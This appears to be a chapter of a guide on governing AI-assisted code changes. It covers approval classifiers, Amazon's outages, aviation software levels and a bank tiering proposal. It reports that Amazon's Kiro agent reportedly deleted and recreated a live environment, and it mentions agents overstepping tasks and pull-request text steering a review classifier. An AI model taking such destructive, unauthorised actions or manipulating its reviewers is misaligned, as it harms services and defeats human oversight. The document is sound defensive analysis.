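Fast recovery also depends on somebody noticing the problem. When the shop's account lock left the phone app unprotected, there were no errors to see, so a flag that takes seconds to turn off would not have helped. Internal use won't reveal every problem either. Anthropic's employees probably don't pay for Claude Code the way customers do, so they are unlikely to notice many billing errors.

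Anthropic and Cursor sort an agent's individual actions in much the same way while it works. A team needs this second kind of sorting because an agent can delete a live database without opening a pull request. People who have to approve every action soon stop reading the requests, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users accepted 93% of them. In auto mode, the agent can read files and edit the project without asking, because version control lets someone review the edits later. A classifier checks most other actions against what the user asked for, and blocks those that could destroy data irreversibly or send it outside the company. Gomes and McPeak's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* describes a similar classifier at Cursor that is stricter when the stakes are higher. It blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and the agent can often find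 a safer way to continue, so only about 7% of chats lead to an interruption. Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of a small set of real cases in which an agent had overstepped, and Anthropic says auto mode shouldn't replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

### The version that Anthropic sells

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026) announced the commercial version on 23 November. That version includes an AI reviewer, an agent that fixes problems in open pull requests, and Claude Approvals, which applies a team's own rules about who must approve what.

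A team writes these rules in a file in its repository. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* explains that the rules might require two people to approve billing code, but only one to approve test data that has passed AI review. A rule can depend on facts, such as the number of edited lines, or on a classifier's judgement of risk. If several rules match a change, the strictest one applies. A team can start in "observe mode", in which the system reports its decisions without enforcing them, much like Vercel's first phase.

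The product allows a much looser process than the one the Claude Code team describes for itself. A change's author can count as the one required person, and Claude's approval can satisfy a GitHub rule that requires one approval. If a rule lets Claude approve without first requiring a review, Claude can approve an unreviewed change.

*Claude Approvals* (Mawer, 2026) criticises one of Anthropic's starter policies, which lets almost any change merge once it passes AI review, even if no person except its author has looked at it. The system always requires a person to approve changes to the approval policy itself and a few other files. Those files don't include CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md, which hold agents' standing instructions, or anything in the folder for GitHub's continuous integration files.

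Anthropic is more cautious about these files elsewhere. Osmani (2026), in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code*, explains that the command for submitting a change won't commit edits to CLAUDE.md or to the continuous integration folder, so the developer must commit them separately. This makes the edit deliberate but doesn't involve a second person, even though CLAUDE.md works as a project constitution.

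Mawer proposes that classifiers should be able to add reviewers but never remove them. Wrongly adding a reviewer takes a few minutes of the team's time, while wrongly removing one may let a dangerous change go live. Anthropic itself warns that the text of a pull request can steer a classifier's answer. Mawer would still let AI approve changes on narrow, low-risk paths chosen by fixed rules.

This is safer than the Claude Code team's approach but saves less time, because a fixed rule can't distinguish a harmless edit from a risky one in the same file. As a compromise, the shop could let a classifier remove the reviewer from changes that are easy to reverse because they sit behind a feature flag and can't touch stored data, payments or permissions. For everything else, including CLAUDE.md, a fixed rule would require approval from someone other than the author, and the classifier could only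 add a second reviewer.

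## Amazon: extra checks for critical systems

The Claude Code team sets the number of approvers for each change separately. In March 2026, after several outages on its shopping site, Amazon reportedly used a simpler rule that required stricter checks for every change to a list of critical systems. At the time, Amazon was disputing *Financial Times* reports that AI tools had contributed to the outages and that some engineers now needed permission to release AI-assisted changes. Those reports relied on unnamed employees and leaked documents, which are publicly known mainly through short quotations in the press.

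### The December disruption

In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer failed in one region of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Customers use Cost Explorer to see what they spend on AWS. The affected region was in mainland China, according to GeekWire.

The *Financial Times* brought the event to wide attention in February 2026. According to GeekWire, four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the interruption lasted 13 hours. They said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes, and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the setup the service runs in.

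Amazon replied that the cause was user error, not AI, and that someone had misconfigured a role (a set of permissions that a person or program can use). The company called the interruption brief and extremely limited, without giving its length, and said no customer had asked about it. It didn't deny that Kiro was involved. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes Amazon's explanation that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the employee had "broader permissions than expected".

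These accounts are compatible, because Kiro decided to delete the environment and its permissions allowed it to. Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have done the same, though someone repairing a live service would probably have tried something less drastic first. Narrower permissions are still the more dependable remedy, because a team can't be sure what an agent will choose to do.

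Amazon's new safeguards included mandatory peer review for access to production (live) systems. As Amazon describes it, this rule isn't specific to AI tools.

The *Financial Times* also reported a second disruption. Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems* identifies the tool involved as Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant. Amazon called the claim that this event affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in the company. Too few details are public to determine what would have prevented it.

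### The March outages

On 2 March 2026, Amazon's checkout showed customers the wrong delivery times. NDTV, citing a *Business Insider* report on internal documents, says the AI assistant Q was part of the cause.

A larger failure followed on 5 March. Rooprai (2026) reported for Reuters that it began at about 2 pm Eastern time and had largely eased by 8:16 pm. Shoppers complained that they couldn't check out or see their past orders, and that prices kept changing. Amazon attributed the outage to "a software code deployment". According to the internal documents, as reported by NDTV, someone had deployed the change without going through the company's formal documentation and approval process.

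The *Financial Times* counted four high-severity incidents in one week, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). The 5 March outage was one of them, and the delivery-time fault was probably another. Hardly any details of the others are public.

NDTV reports 120,000 lost orders on 2 March and 6.3 million on 5 March, but it takes both figures from *Business Insider*'s account of the documents and so doesn't independently confirm them. Reuters gives no figure for lost orders. It cites a peak of about 22,000 user reports on Downdetector, an outage-tracking website, which can't confirm or refute a count of orders. A loss of 6.3 million would mean about a million orders an hour. Amazon may have estimated it by comparing actual sales with expected sales, in which case it would include purchases that customers only delayed until the next day. The figure is best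 treated as one outlet's report of an internal estimate.

### What Amazon disputes

Amazon's retail technology teams discussed the outages at their weekly operations meeting on 10 March. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the shopping site's technology, had emailed staff that the meeting would introduce new guardrails, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026). One would reportedly require junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer to sign off their AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied, both to *Fortune* and in a public statement, that there was such a requirement.

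| Question | Press reports from documents or employees | Amazon's statements |
|---|---|---|
| What caused the December disruption? | Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment | A user error in setting permissions |
| Did AI contribute to the retail outages? | A draft document named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in incidents since the third quarter of 2025 | One incident involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code |
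| Do junior and mid-level engineers need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes? | Yes | No |

The two sides disagree less on the second question than they seem to. The draft document covered several months of incidents, while Amazon's statement covers outages from about a week. "AI-written code" is also a narrower category than "AI-assisted changes". Amazon says that in the one incident involving AI, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The engineer may have written all of the resulting change by hand.

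Amazon also says the cause of that incident was "unrelated to AI", which is hard to reconcile with its own description of an engineer acting on advice that the tool drew from an outdated wiki. Someone reading the wiki page directly might have noticed its age. Amazon's other explanation, that its systems let a user error have a broader impact than it should have, is a more convincing account of why the damage was so large.

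Someone deleted the reference to "GenAI-assisted changes" before the meeting, according to the *Financial Times*, which saw both versions. They could have done so to avoid embarrassment or to correct a claim that the evidence didn't support. Roytburg adds that, in CNBC's account of the documents, Treadwell acknowledged that the company had not fully established best practices and safeguards for generative AI. Treadwell could have thought this even if AI had caused few of the outages.

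The accounts contradict each other on senior sign-off. Treadwell may have proposed the rule and then dropped it, or the *Financial Times* may have misunderstood his email. Amazon says the newspaper corrected some of its initial claims, but doesn't specify which. There is no public evidence that the rule took effect.

### The 90-day reset

The press reports of a second policy are easier to reconcile with Amazon's denial. In an internal document that *Business Insider* obtained, Treadwell described "temporary safety practices" that would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the shopping site. CNBC reported the "controlled friction" as well. The remaining details come from *Business Insider* by way of NDTV:

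- The reset would last 90 days and cover about 335 "Tier-1" systems, which can directly affect customers. (Amazon's tiers classify systems rather than changes.)
- Two people had to review an engineer's work before any change.
- Engineers had to use an internal tool to document the change and obtain approval.
- An automated system would apply Amazon's central rules for reliability.

In its public statement, Amazon denied only that it had introduced new approval requirements "for engineers working with AI tools". That wording doesn't cover a rule for all changes to certain systems, whether a person or an AI wrote them, so the statement could be accurate even if Amazon did introduce the reset.

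Treadwell also promised more durable safeguards, both "deterministic and agentic". A deterministic safeguard is a fixed rule, such as refusing any deployment without two recorded approvals. An agentic one uses an AI agent, which might compare a proposed change with the causes of past outages and detect dangers that no rule covers. Like the classifiers in Mawer's proposal, such an agent should be able to add requirements but not waive them.

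The documentation requirement addresses the reported cause of the 5 March outage. But Amazon already had a formal process, and someone deployed the change without following it. A stricter rule won't help if engineers can still bypass it, so the deployment system has to block any change that lacks the necessary approvals.

The rules also need an exception for emergencies. If the outage really lost a million orders an hour, waiting thirty minutes for two reviewers to approve the repair would lose another 500,000. The engineer on call should be able to restore the previous version immediately, with a review afterwards. A new fix is riskier than restoring code that worked yesterday, so at least one other person should still have to approve it first.

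Is a second reviewer worth the time? Suppose each reviewer independently catches half of the dangerous faults, so the second catches a quarter of the original total. Suppose also that the second review costs $60 and that each lost order costs Amazon $1 in profit. If *p* is the chance that a change would cause an outage as large as the reported one, the second review pays for itself when

0.25 × *p* × $6,300,000 > $60

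or when *p* is above about one in 26,000. If the order figure is ten times too high, the threshold is still only about one in 2,600. An average change to the checkout could plausibly exceed either threshold, but a corrected spelling mistake on the same page probably wouldn't. The calculation leaves out the cost of delay and assumes that enough qualified reviewers are available.

### No published assessment

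If the reset began around the time of the meeting, its 90 days ended in early June 2026. Amazon doesn't appear to have said publicly whether it ended then or continued, or whether it reduced outages. Treadwell moved to AWS on 1 August. Garman, Brown and Treadwell announced the move in messages to employees, without mentioning the reset.

*An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) presents a memo, published by Amazon in October, that suggests how the company might judge such a policy. In it, senior engineers recommend measuring long-term outcomes. They call metrics such as AI usage and the number of code changes and reviews "deeply flawed", though they also find that these metrics currently correlate well with results that matter. By this standard, Amazon should judge the reset by outages and the time engineers spent on it, since a count of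 completed reviews would show only that people followed the rule.

Even a fall in outages would be weak evidence that the reset worked, because the reset followed an unusually bad week. If the site normally averages one severe incident a week and the incidents are independent, a given week has about a 2% chance of four or more, and a year has roughly a 63% chance of at least one such week. The following weeks would usually be quieter even if Amazon did nothing. Treadwell saw a trend going back to 2025, so chance may not be the whole explanation, but Amazon describes that week's outages as separate and unrelated.

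Amazon could have learned more by comparing the Tier-1 systems with its other systems over the same months. Better still, it could have started the reset on a random half of the Tier-1 systems and on the rest a month later.

### Which trigger would have applied?

The reported policies use three triggers for stricter review: whether AI was involved, how senior the author is, and how important the system is. The first two are meant to predict the chance of a serious defect, while the system's importance mostly affects how large the loss would be.

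One internal document also reportedly described a high-impact configuration change by a single operator. The incident may have been one of the March outages. The case is a useful test because a configuration change can take down a service without anyone editing its code.

| Incident | AI involvement | Junior or mid-level author | Critical system |
|---|---|---|---|
| December: Kiro deletes an environment | Yes, if the rule covers actions as well as code | Unknown | Probably not |
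| 2 March: wrong delivery times | Yes for AI-assisted changes, no for AI-written code | Unknown | Yes |
| 5 March: shopping site outage | Apparently not | Unknown | Yes |
| Configuration change by one operator | No, if the rule covers only AI-written code | Unknown | Yes, if the list includes the system |

The entries for 2 March and 5 March are based on the assumption that the delivery-time fault was the one incident that Amazon says involved an AI tool. They also show only whether a rule would have required extra review, and the reviewer might still have missed the fault.

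A rule about AI-written code might have missed all four cases. Kiro's deletion may never have gone through a pull request, so the rule would have to cover an agent's actions on live systems. For the 2 March fault, the rule would also have to cover advice from AI tools. That is difficult to enforce, because an engineer who asks a tool a question and then types the change leaves no trace of the tool in the code. The company would have to rely on engineers to report that they had used AI, and reporting it would mean a longer wait for approval.

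AI involvement also becomes a less useful trigger as more engineers use AI. In the memo that Terkowitz presents, Amazon's senior engineers expect AI to be at the centre of software engineering. If nearly every change involves AI, nearly every change will go to the stricter tier, as it would under a uniform rule. AI involvement might not identify the riskier changes either. In Danjou's data, AI-assisted changes broke the main version of the code less often than others, although the two groups may have differed in many other ways.

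The author's seniority is easy to check, but none of the public accounts of these incidents include it. Experience probably reduces mistakes, but a job title is a crude measure of experience. A junior engineer who has maintained a service for two years may know it better than a senior engineer who joined the team last week. Senior engineers may also have wider permissions, so exempting them could leave out some of the people who can do the most damage.

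The sign-off rule in the *Financial Times* report would have applied only to AI-assisted changes by junior or mid-level engineers. It might have covered the December disruption and the 2 March fault, depending on the engineers' seniority, but apparently not the 5 March outage, which was by far the largest.

The system's importance would have triggered extra checks for both March outages and probably for the configuration change. It's also the easiest trigger to enforce, because the deployment tool can identify the system being changed without identifying who or what wrote the change.

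The reset probably would not have covered the December disruption, because it applied to the shopping site, not AWS. A tool for viewing costs might not count as critical anyway, in which case excluding it would be reasonable, since the failure apparently did little harm. The underlying permissions problem is more worrying, because the same mistake in a more important system could be disastrous. Limits on what an agent can delete should therefore apply to every system, including those whose ordinary changes need little review.

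### What a list of critical systems leaves out

A list of critical systems can miss the components they depend on. The bad advice in March came from an outdated wiki, which few people would think to list alongside the checkout. The online shop could have the same problem if it listed its checkout but not the function that calculates delivery dates. The team should trace what each critical system uses and add any component whose failure would stop that system or give customers wrong information.

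Amazon's reported criterion, whether a system can directly affect customers, is also too narrow. The shop's nightly job that deletes old stock records belongs on the list because its mistakes can be permanent, even though customers wouldn't notice them at first.

The list is also too coarse to use alone. If it includes the checkout, a spelling correction there needs two reviewers, just like a new way of charging cards. The shop could exempt edits if an automatic check confirms that they change only displayed text. This would keep most of the protection and spare reviewers some pointless work.

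Knowing that AI was involved can still help a team choose the right check. An agent working on a live system should have narrow permissions and need a person's approval before it deletes anything. A tool that gives advice from internal documents should show the engineer which page it used and when that page was last updated, so that the engineer can judge whether to trust it, since a second reviewer of the code might never see the page.

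## Regulated software: aviation levels and a proposal for finance

Amazon reportedly picked its critical systems by whether they could directly affect customers. Aviation ranks software more systematically, using five levels based on the harm it could do. Holloway's *Making the Implicit Explicit* traces the industry's software standard to 1982 and the five levels to 1992. The current edition, DO-178C, dates from 2011. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both accept it as a way to show that an aircraft's software is safe enough to fly. Cars, railways and medical devices have comparable standards.

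### How a possible failure sets the level

Before anyone writes the software, engineers list the ways each aircraft function could fail and work out how each failure would affect the aircraft and the people aboard. According to LDRA's *DO-178C Technical Briefing*, the severity of these failures determines a level, which the engineers then assign to the subsystems involved. The level sets how many of DO-178C's objectives the developers must meet, and how many of those someone independent must check. One objective is that the main requirements are accurate, unambiguous and free of conflicts.

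Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* lists the numbers. Rushby (2017), a computer scientist at the research institute SRI, gives the same numbers for Levels A to D.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

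Level B has only two fewer objectives than Level A, but twelve fewer that need independent checking, so the two levels differ more in who does the checking than in what is checked. The amount of work drops most between Levels C and D. At Level D, according to *A Lean and Highly-automated Model-Based Software Development Process Based on DO-178C/DO-331* (2020), the objectives for verifying the code itself no longer apply. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) gives passenger entertainment as an example of Level E.

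Rapita Systems also lists a maximum failure rate for each level. For catastrophic failures, the limit is one in a billion flight hours. Nobody could demonstrate this by flying the aircraft, because it would take three billion hours without a failure, by the same 3/*n* rule applied to Vercel's record. Aviation therefore relies heavily on evidence of how people built and checked the software.

### Test coverage at Levels A and C

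DO-178C requires developers to write tests from the requirements. At Levels A to C, they must also measure how much of the code those tests exercise, which Level D does not require. Level C requires statement coverage, meaning that every statement runs at least once. At Level B, every decision must also come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), in which the tests must show that each condition within a decision can change the result by itself.

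Suppose an aircraft's thrust reversers, which slow it after landing, should deploy only if the pilot has pulled a lever and the left or right wheels are carrying weight. One test in which the reversers deploy is enough to run the statement that deploys them. MC/DC takes four tests:

| Test | Lever pulled | Weight on left wheels | Weight on right wheels | Deploy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
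| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the lever, tests 1 and 3 only in the left wheels, and tests 3 and 4 only in the right wheels. If a programmer had written "or" where the rule needs "and", test 1 would still pass, but test 3 would fail because the reversers would deploy in mid-air. MC/DC requires at least *n* + 1 tests for a decision with *n* conditions, while trying every combination requires 2^*n*. For ten conditions, that is 11 tests instead of 1,024.

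A sensible team would test the mid-air case at any level, since the requirement rules it out. Coverage matters because it shows when somebody forgot to write such a test. *Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics* (2017) explains that a gap in coverage means either that requirements are missing or that the code does something nobody specified. This should be useful with coding agents, which sometimes add features nobody requested. If the tests come only from the requirements, an unrequested feature will usually appear as code that no test runs.

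Coverage can't reveal missing code. If the programmer had left out the wheel check, two tests of the lever would achieve full MC/DC. Only a test written from the requirement would find the fault.

### What counts as an independent check

LDRA's *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification* explains that independence in DO-178C requires the checker to be someone other than the developer, but both can work for the same organisation. For some tests, the person who writes the test must not have written the code. A tool can replace the human checker if it does an equivalent job.

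The purpose is to stop one misinterpretation from affecting both the software and its verification. A second copy of the same AI model is therefore a doubtful checker, because it may repeat the first copy's misinterpretation.

### A hazard analysis for the online shop

In most of the company systems described so far, a person or program assesses each change as it arrives. In aviation, engineers set the software's level beforehand, and it applies to every edit. Even a one-character change to Level A software falls under Level A, however confident its author is, and a misleading title or hidden instruction in a pull request can't lower the level.

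The online shop could do a simple version of this in an afternoon. For each function, the team would consider what happens if it stops and what happens if it keeps running but does the wrong thing, then set the level by the worse outcome.

| Function | If it stops | If it does the wrong thing | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order page | Customers can't see their orders | A stranger reads a customer's address | High |
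| Deletion of old stock records | The database grows | Current records disappear | High |
| Delivery dates | The site shows no date | Customers plan around a wrong date | Medium |
| Loyalty banner | The page has a gap | The banner looks ugly | Low |

A team that considered only outages would think the first two functions were unimportant. The table also resolves two cases that were difficult under Farrag's guide: the one-line permission check and the job that deletes stock records.

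Its weakness is that people have to think of each possible failure in advance. If nobody at the shop realises that the order page could show one customer's order to another, the page will get a low level, and every later change to it will get too little checking. The team should therefore revisit the table after each incident and whenever a function gains a new use.

Like Amazon's list, these levels are too coarse for a spelling correction. Aviation allocates levels to subsystems, and the shop could do something similar. If it keeps the order page's wording in a separate file that the program can only display, that file can have a low level of its own. The team has to make sure the file can't also contain links or code, which could do much more harm than a spelling mistake.

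### What aviation regulators have said about AI-written code

Neither the FAA nor EASA appears to have issued rules specifically for AI-written code. Most of their work on AI concerns systems that operate in or around aircraft, such as software that recognises a runway from camera images. The latest draft of EASA's main guidance, released for comment in June (EASA, 2026), extends the guidance to more AI techniques and to operations in which no human may be present.

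The closest statement is in a paper about AI tools in approved aviation organisations, which EASA (2026) presented to Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September. According to the paper, a tool may not need qualification (a formal demonstration that it works reliably enough for its purpose) if someone fully and independently verifies its output. People who rely on the output in safety-related work without verifying it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

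This extends a principle that aviation already applies to ordinary code generators and compilers. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) describes the rule, which requires a tool to be qualified if developers want to use its output without fully verifying it by hand.

This principle places stricter requirements on AI reviewers than on AI authors. A coding agent could write Level A code without being qualified if people then did all the verification. But if an AI reviewer replaced one of those people, the team would have to qualify it because they would be relying on its judgement. Seres (2025), in *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs*, considered qualifying language models infeasible at the time. One likely obstacle is that qualification requires consistent operation, and a model can give different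 answers to the same question.

AI-written code therefore isn't barred from aircraft, but it effectively can't be used there with only light review. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding*, argue that accepting a model's code with minimal review may be adequate for low-stakes consumer software but offers no path to certification. Their alternative puts AI-written Java through formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check a program against its specification. They describe the resulting evidence as a step towards certification, not a replacement for it.

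The savings from AI may also be smaller in aviation than elsewhere. If writing code accounted for a fifth of a project's cost, an agent that wrote it for free would cut the total by at most a fifth, because the cost of verification would remain.

More specific guidance may follow. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists trustworthy AI tools as a separate strand of the agency's work for 2024–2027. A draft international standard on AI and functional safety, ISO 22440, has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, according to *AI-based Tooling* (2026), a presentation from ELISA, a project on the use of Linux in safety-critical systems.

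### Three tiers for regulated finance

Banks have no equivalent of DO-178C for AI-written code. Kang (2026), in *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering*, proposes a framework for coding agents in regulated industries, with a bank as the main example. It sorts tasks into tiers, of which Tier 1 is the strictest, using four factors: whether a regulator requires human oversight of the function, how close the code is to customers, whether the team can reverse the change without harming customers, and how sensitive the data is.

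| Tier | What puts a task there | What people do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Human in the loop | It affects a function that the regulator reserves for human oversight | Approve the agent's approach before it writes code, then approve the release | Change the threshold for approving loans |
| 2. Human over the loop | Customers use the code directly, or it supports them indirectly and is irreversible or involves personal data | Approve the release | Change the money-transfer screen in the bank's app |
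| 3. Automated with monitoring | The task has low impact on every factor | Respond to alerts after release | Add a field to an internal log |

In every tier, the system records why it chose the tier, how the agent produced the code, and the results of tests and security scans. Tiers 1 and 2 add the reviewer's identity and a signed approval. Tier 1 also requires the reviewer's reasons, the times of the review and a record of any changes to the agent's approach. Kang would link these records cryptographically so that any later alteration could be detected. These records are considerably more extensive than the written risk assessment that Vercel keeps for its auditors.

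To detect rubber-stamping, Kang also proposes tracking how long reviewers take and how often they modify the agent's work. This would reveal, for example, a Tier 1 reviewer who approves every proposal within a minute.

A task can move to a lighter tier after at least 20 consecutive deployments without anomalies, provided that reviewers rejected fewer than 5% and the compliance department agrees. Twenty such deployments are weak evidence because they rule out only failure rates above about 14%, so the decision would have to depend mostly on the compliance department's judgement.

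### Gaps in the sorting rule

Kang lists three properties of the sorting rule and sketches a proof of each. One is that raising any risk factor never leads to less oversight. The published procedure doesn't have this property, because it checks the rules in the wrong order.

The procedure can give a task less oversight because customers use the code directly. For example, a piece of code might feed directly into the bank's loan decisions but not be on the regulator's list itself. If the code is purely internal, a late step in the procedure checks for such connections and puts the task in Tier 1. If customers also use the code directly, an earlier step puts the task in Tier 2, which has less oversight, and the procedure stops before reaching that check.

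The same ordering weakens the safeguard for uncertain classifications. Kang intends all of these to go to Tier 1, but the procedure checks for uncertainty only after it has sent customer-facing tasks to Tier 2. Checking for uncertainty and connections before applying the Tier 2 rules would fix both problems.

Reordering wouldn't fix the treatment of internal code. Irreversibility and personal data raise a task to Tier 2 only if the code supports customers indirectly. A purely internal job that permanently deletes former employees' records would go to Tier 3, with no human approval, even though Kang says that tier is for tasks with low impact on every factor. A hazard analysis would probably have revealed this problem, because it starts with what the job could destroy.

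### The match with the Bank of Thailand's policy

Kang tests the framework against the Bank of Thailand's September 2025 policy on AI risk. As Kang describes it, the policy requires human participation or oversight whenever AI performs strategic functions, including approving credit, opening accounts, and approving deposits, withdrawals or transfers. Kang bases the trigger for Tier 1 on this list, much as Meta's system uses a financial-reporting law to exclude certain code.

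The policy, however, concerns AI that takes part in such decisions. An agent that writes a bank's lending software doesn't approve loans, and the finished program may be a fixed set of rules with no AI in it. Kang argues that the need for oversight carries over to development because the bank is responsible for its code whoever wrote it. That is a good reason for the bank to check the code, but it doesn't show that this policy requires the bank to do so.

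Kang divides the policy into 18 requirements and matches 17 to parts of the framework. The remaining one, telling customers about the use of AI, doesn't apply to development tools. Elsewhere, Kang counts nine out of ten areas as matched. Some of the matches are loose. For example, banks usually organise risk control in three lines of defence: the business itself, its risk and compliance staff, and internal audit. Kang matches these to the coding agent, the human reviewer and the monitoring system, which is a different division of responsibility.

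Kang says that neither the Bank of Thailand nor any bank's compliance staff has validated the mapping, and that matching a requirement isn't the same as complying with it. A bank could use the mapping as a checklist for its own lawyers, but shouldn't present it to an examiner as proof of compliance.

### Reworking the speed estimate

Kang estimates that the framework would preserve 84–97% of the speed of ungoverned coding agents, with a central estimate of 91%. Kang reached these figures by assuming, rather than measuring, how many tasks fall into each tier and how fast work proceeds there, then averaging the speeds.

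| | Conservative | Moderate | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 3 | 60% of tasks, at 95% speed | 70%, at 98% | 80%, at 100% |
| Tier 2 | 25%, at 80% | 20%, at 85% | 15%, at 90% |
| Tier 1 | 15%, at 45% | 10%, at 55% | 5%, at 65% |
| Kang's average | 84% | 91% | 97% |
| Average based on time | 78% | 88% | 96% |

Averaging the speeds gives too high a result. Suppose two tasks would each take an hour without governance, and one of them runs at half speed. Together they take three hours instead of two, so the overall speed is 67%, not 75%. The last row corrects for this with

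*overall speed* = 1 ÷ (*s*₁/*v*₁ + *s*₂/*v*₂ + *s*₃/*v*₃)

where *s* is each tier's share of the tasks and *v* is its speed.

The correction is modest, but it shows how much the overall speed depends on Tier 1. In the moderate case, Tier 1 has a tenth of the tasks but causes about 62% of the lost time. A team that works mainly on lending software would have far more Tier 1 tasks. If its tasks were 40% Tier 1, 20% Tier 2 and 40% Tier 3, its overall speed would fall to 73%.

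Both averages also assume that tasks in every tier would take equally long without governance. Kang's fictional walkthrough suggests a larger loss. In it, lowering a loan threshold takes about four hours from start to finish, adding a date filter for customers takes 45 minutes, and adding retry logic to an internal tool takes eight minutes.

If these times were typical and the moderate speeds were right, the loan change would have taken 2.2 hours without governance, and the overall speed would be about 68%. But lowering a threshold may mean changing a single number, which an agent could do as quickly as it adds retry logic. If each of the three tasks took about eight minutes without governance, the overall speed would be about 20%.

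Those two figures describe how long tasks take. Much of the four hours may be spent waiting for a reviewer, during which the agent can work on something else. The number of changes a team completes each week would then fall much less, unless reviewers were already the bottleneck. Kang doesn't say whether the estimate refers to time per task or changes per week.

Kang compares the result with 45–65% under uniform human review. That range is simply the assumed speed of Tier 1 applied to every task, so the advantage of tiers follows from the assumptions. Kang also calls the estimate consistent with a figure of about 81% attributed to Farrag for uniform governance. This looks like 100% minus the 19% slowdown from METR's 2025 trial, which didn't vary governance. (Farrag's guide isn't uniform either.)

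A real test would record the working and waiting time for each task, and the defects that reached customers, before and after a bank adopted the tiers. The model leaves out defects, so even an accurate speed estimate couldn't show whether the bank was safer.

### What other teams can borrow

Rushby (2016), in *Marktoberdorf NATO Summer School 2016, Lecture 2*, noted that no aircraft incidents had resulted from mistakes in implementing the software, though several had resulted from faulty requirements. He also pointed out that DO-178C lists its objectives without a documented rationale. Nobody can tell from the record which of the 71 objectives prevent accidents, so aviation's safety record doesn't by itself justify copying as much of the standard as possible, and an ordinary team can't simply pick the ten most useful objectives.

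The requirement faults are another reason to have someone who knows the business read the specification of a high-level change before the agent starts.

MC/DC is worth borrowing for small, critical rules. For example, the shop's order page should open only if the visitor is signed in and is either a support worker or the customer who placed the order. This rule has the same structure as the thrust-reverser rule. One of the shop's four access tests uses a visitor who hasn't signed in. If an agent deleted the sign-in check, all four tests could still pass, because the page would still refuse a visitor who is neither a support worker nor the right customer. MC/DC would expose this gap, and the team could close it by replacing the anonymous visitor with a support worker whose session has expired.

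Independent checking is also affordable if the team reserves it for high-level functions. Having a colleague spend an hour writing the access tests costs the shop about £60.

Certification-style records are harder to justify. Suppose that tracing every requirement to its code and tests and collecting the signatures takes a day and costs £480. The permission change has an expected loss of £1,000 after a specialist's review, so the records would pay for themselves only if they prevented almost half of that loss. This seems unlikely, because most of the work would document checks that people had already done. The records could never pay for themselves on the size filter, which has an expected loss of £400 before any review.

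A bank or an aircraft manufacturer may also need such records to be allowed to operate. A team with no regulator can get much of the practical benefit from what its tools already store. A pull request records who approved a change and when, and continuous integration keeps the test results. For high-level functions, the team could add one line naming the requirement and another giving the approver's reason. That takes a minute or two and would help whoever investigates when something goes wrong.

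## What uniform and tiered rules cost

Certification-style records would cost the online shop more than they could plausibly save. A team can judge a whole review policy the same way, by adding up the checking time and the expected losses over a typical week.

### The cost of one change

The expected cost of a change is the time people spend checking it plus the average loss from defects that get through:

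*cost* = *t* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*

Here *t* is the checking time. As before, *p* is the probability of a defect, *d* is the share of defects that the check catches, and *L* is the loss if one reaches users. Both *t* and *L* are measured in hours of work. If an hour costs the shop £60, a failure that loses £6,000 in sales counts as 100 hours.

Suppose the shop's team can choose between three checks, and every change has a 5% chance of containing a defect. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

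| Check | What it involves | Time | Defects caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Automatic tests and a quick look | 0.1 hours | 20% |
| Full | A colleague reads the change | 1 hour | 60% |
| Heavy | Agreed tests and a specialist's review | 4 hours | 90% |

A full check takes 0.9 hours longer than a light one and catches another 40% of defects. The extra time is worth it if 0.05 × 0.4 × *L* is more than 0.9, which means the loss *L* is above 45 hours. Similarly, a heavy check is worth its extra three hours if the loss is above 200 hours. A uniform rule therefore takes the fewest total hours, counting both checks and losses, only when nearly all of a team's changes fall into the same loss range.

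### A week of 100 changes

The shop's team merges 70 low-risk, 25 medium-risk and 5 high-risk changes in a week. A defect would take up 1 hour if it were in a low-risk change, 60 hours in a medium-risk change and 500 hours in a high-risk change. The tiered rule gives low-risk changes the light check, medium-risk changes the full check and high-risk changes the heavy check.

| Rule | Checking (hours) | Expected loss (hours) | Total (hours) | Defects reaching users |
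|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light for everything | 10 | 162.8 | 172.8 | 4 |
| Full for everything | 100 | 81.4 | 181.4 | 2 |
| Heavy for everything | 400 | 20.35 | 420.35 | 0.5 |
| Tiered | 52 | 45.3 | 97.3 | 3.3 |

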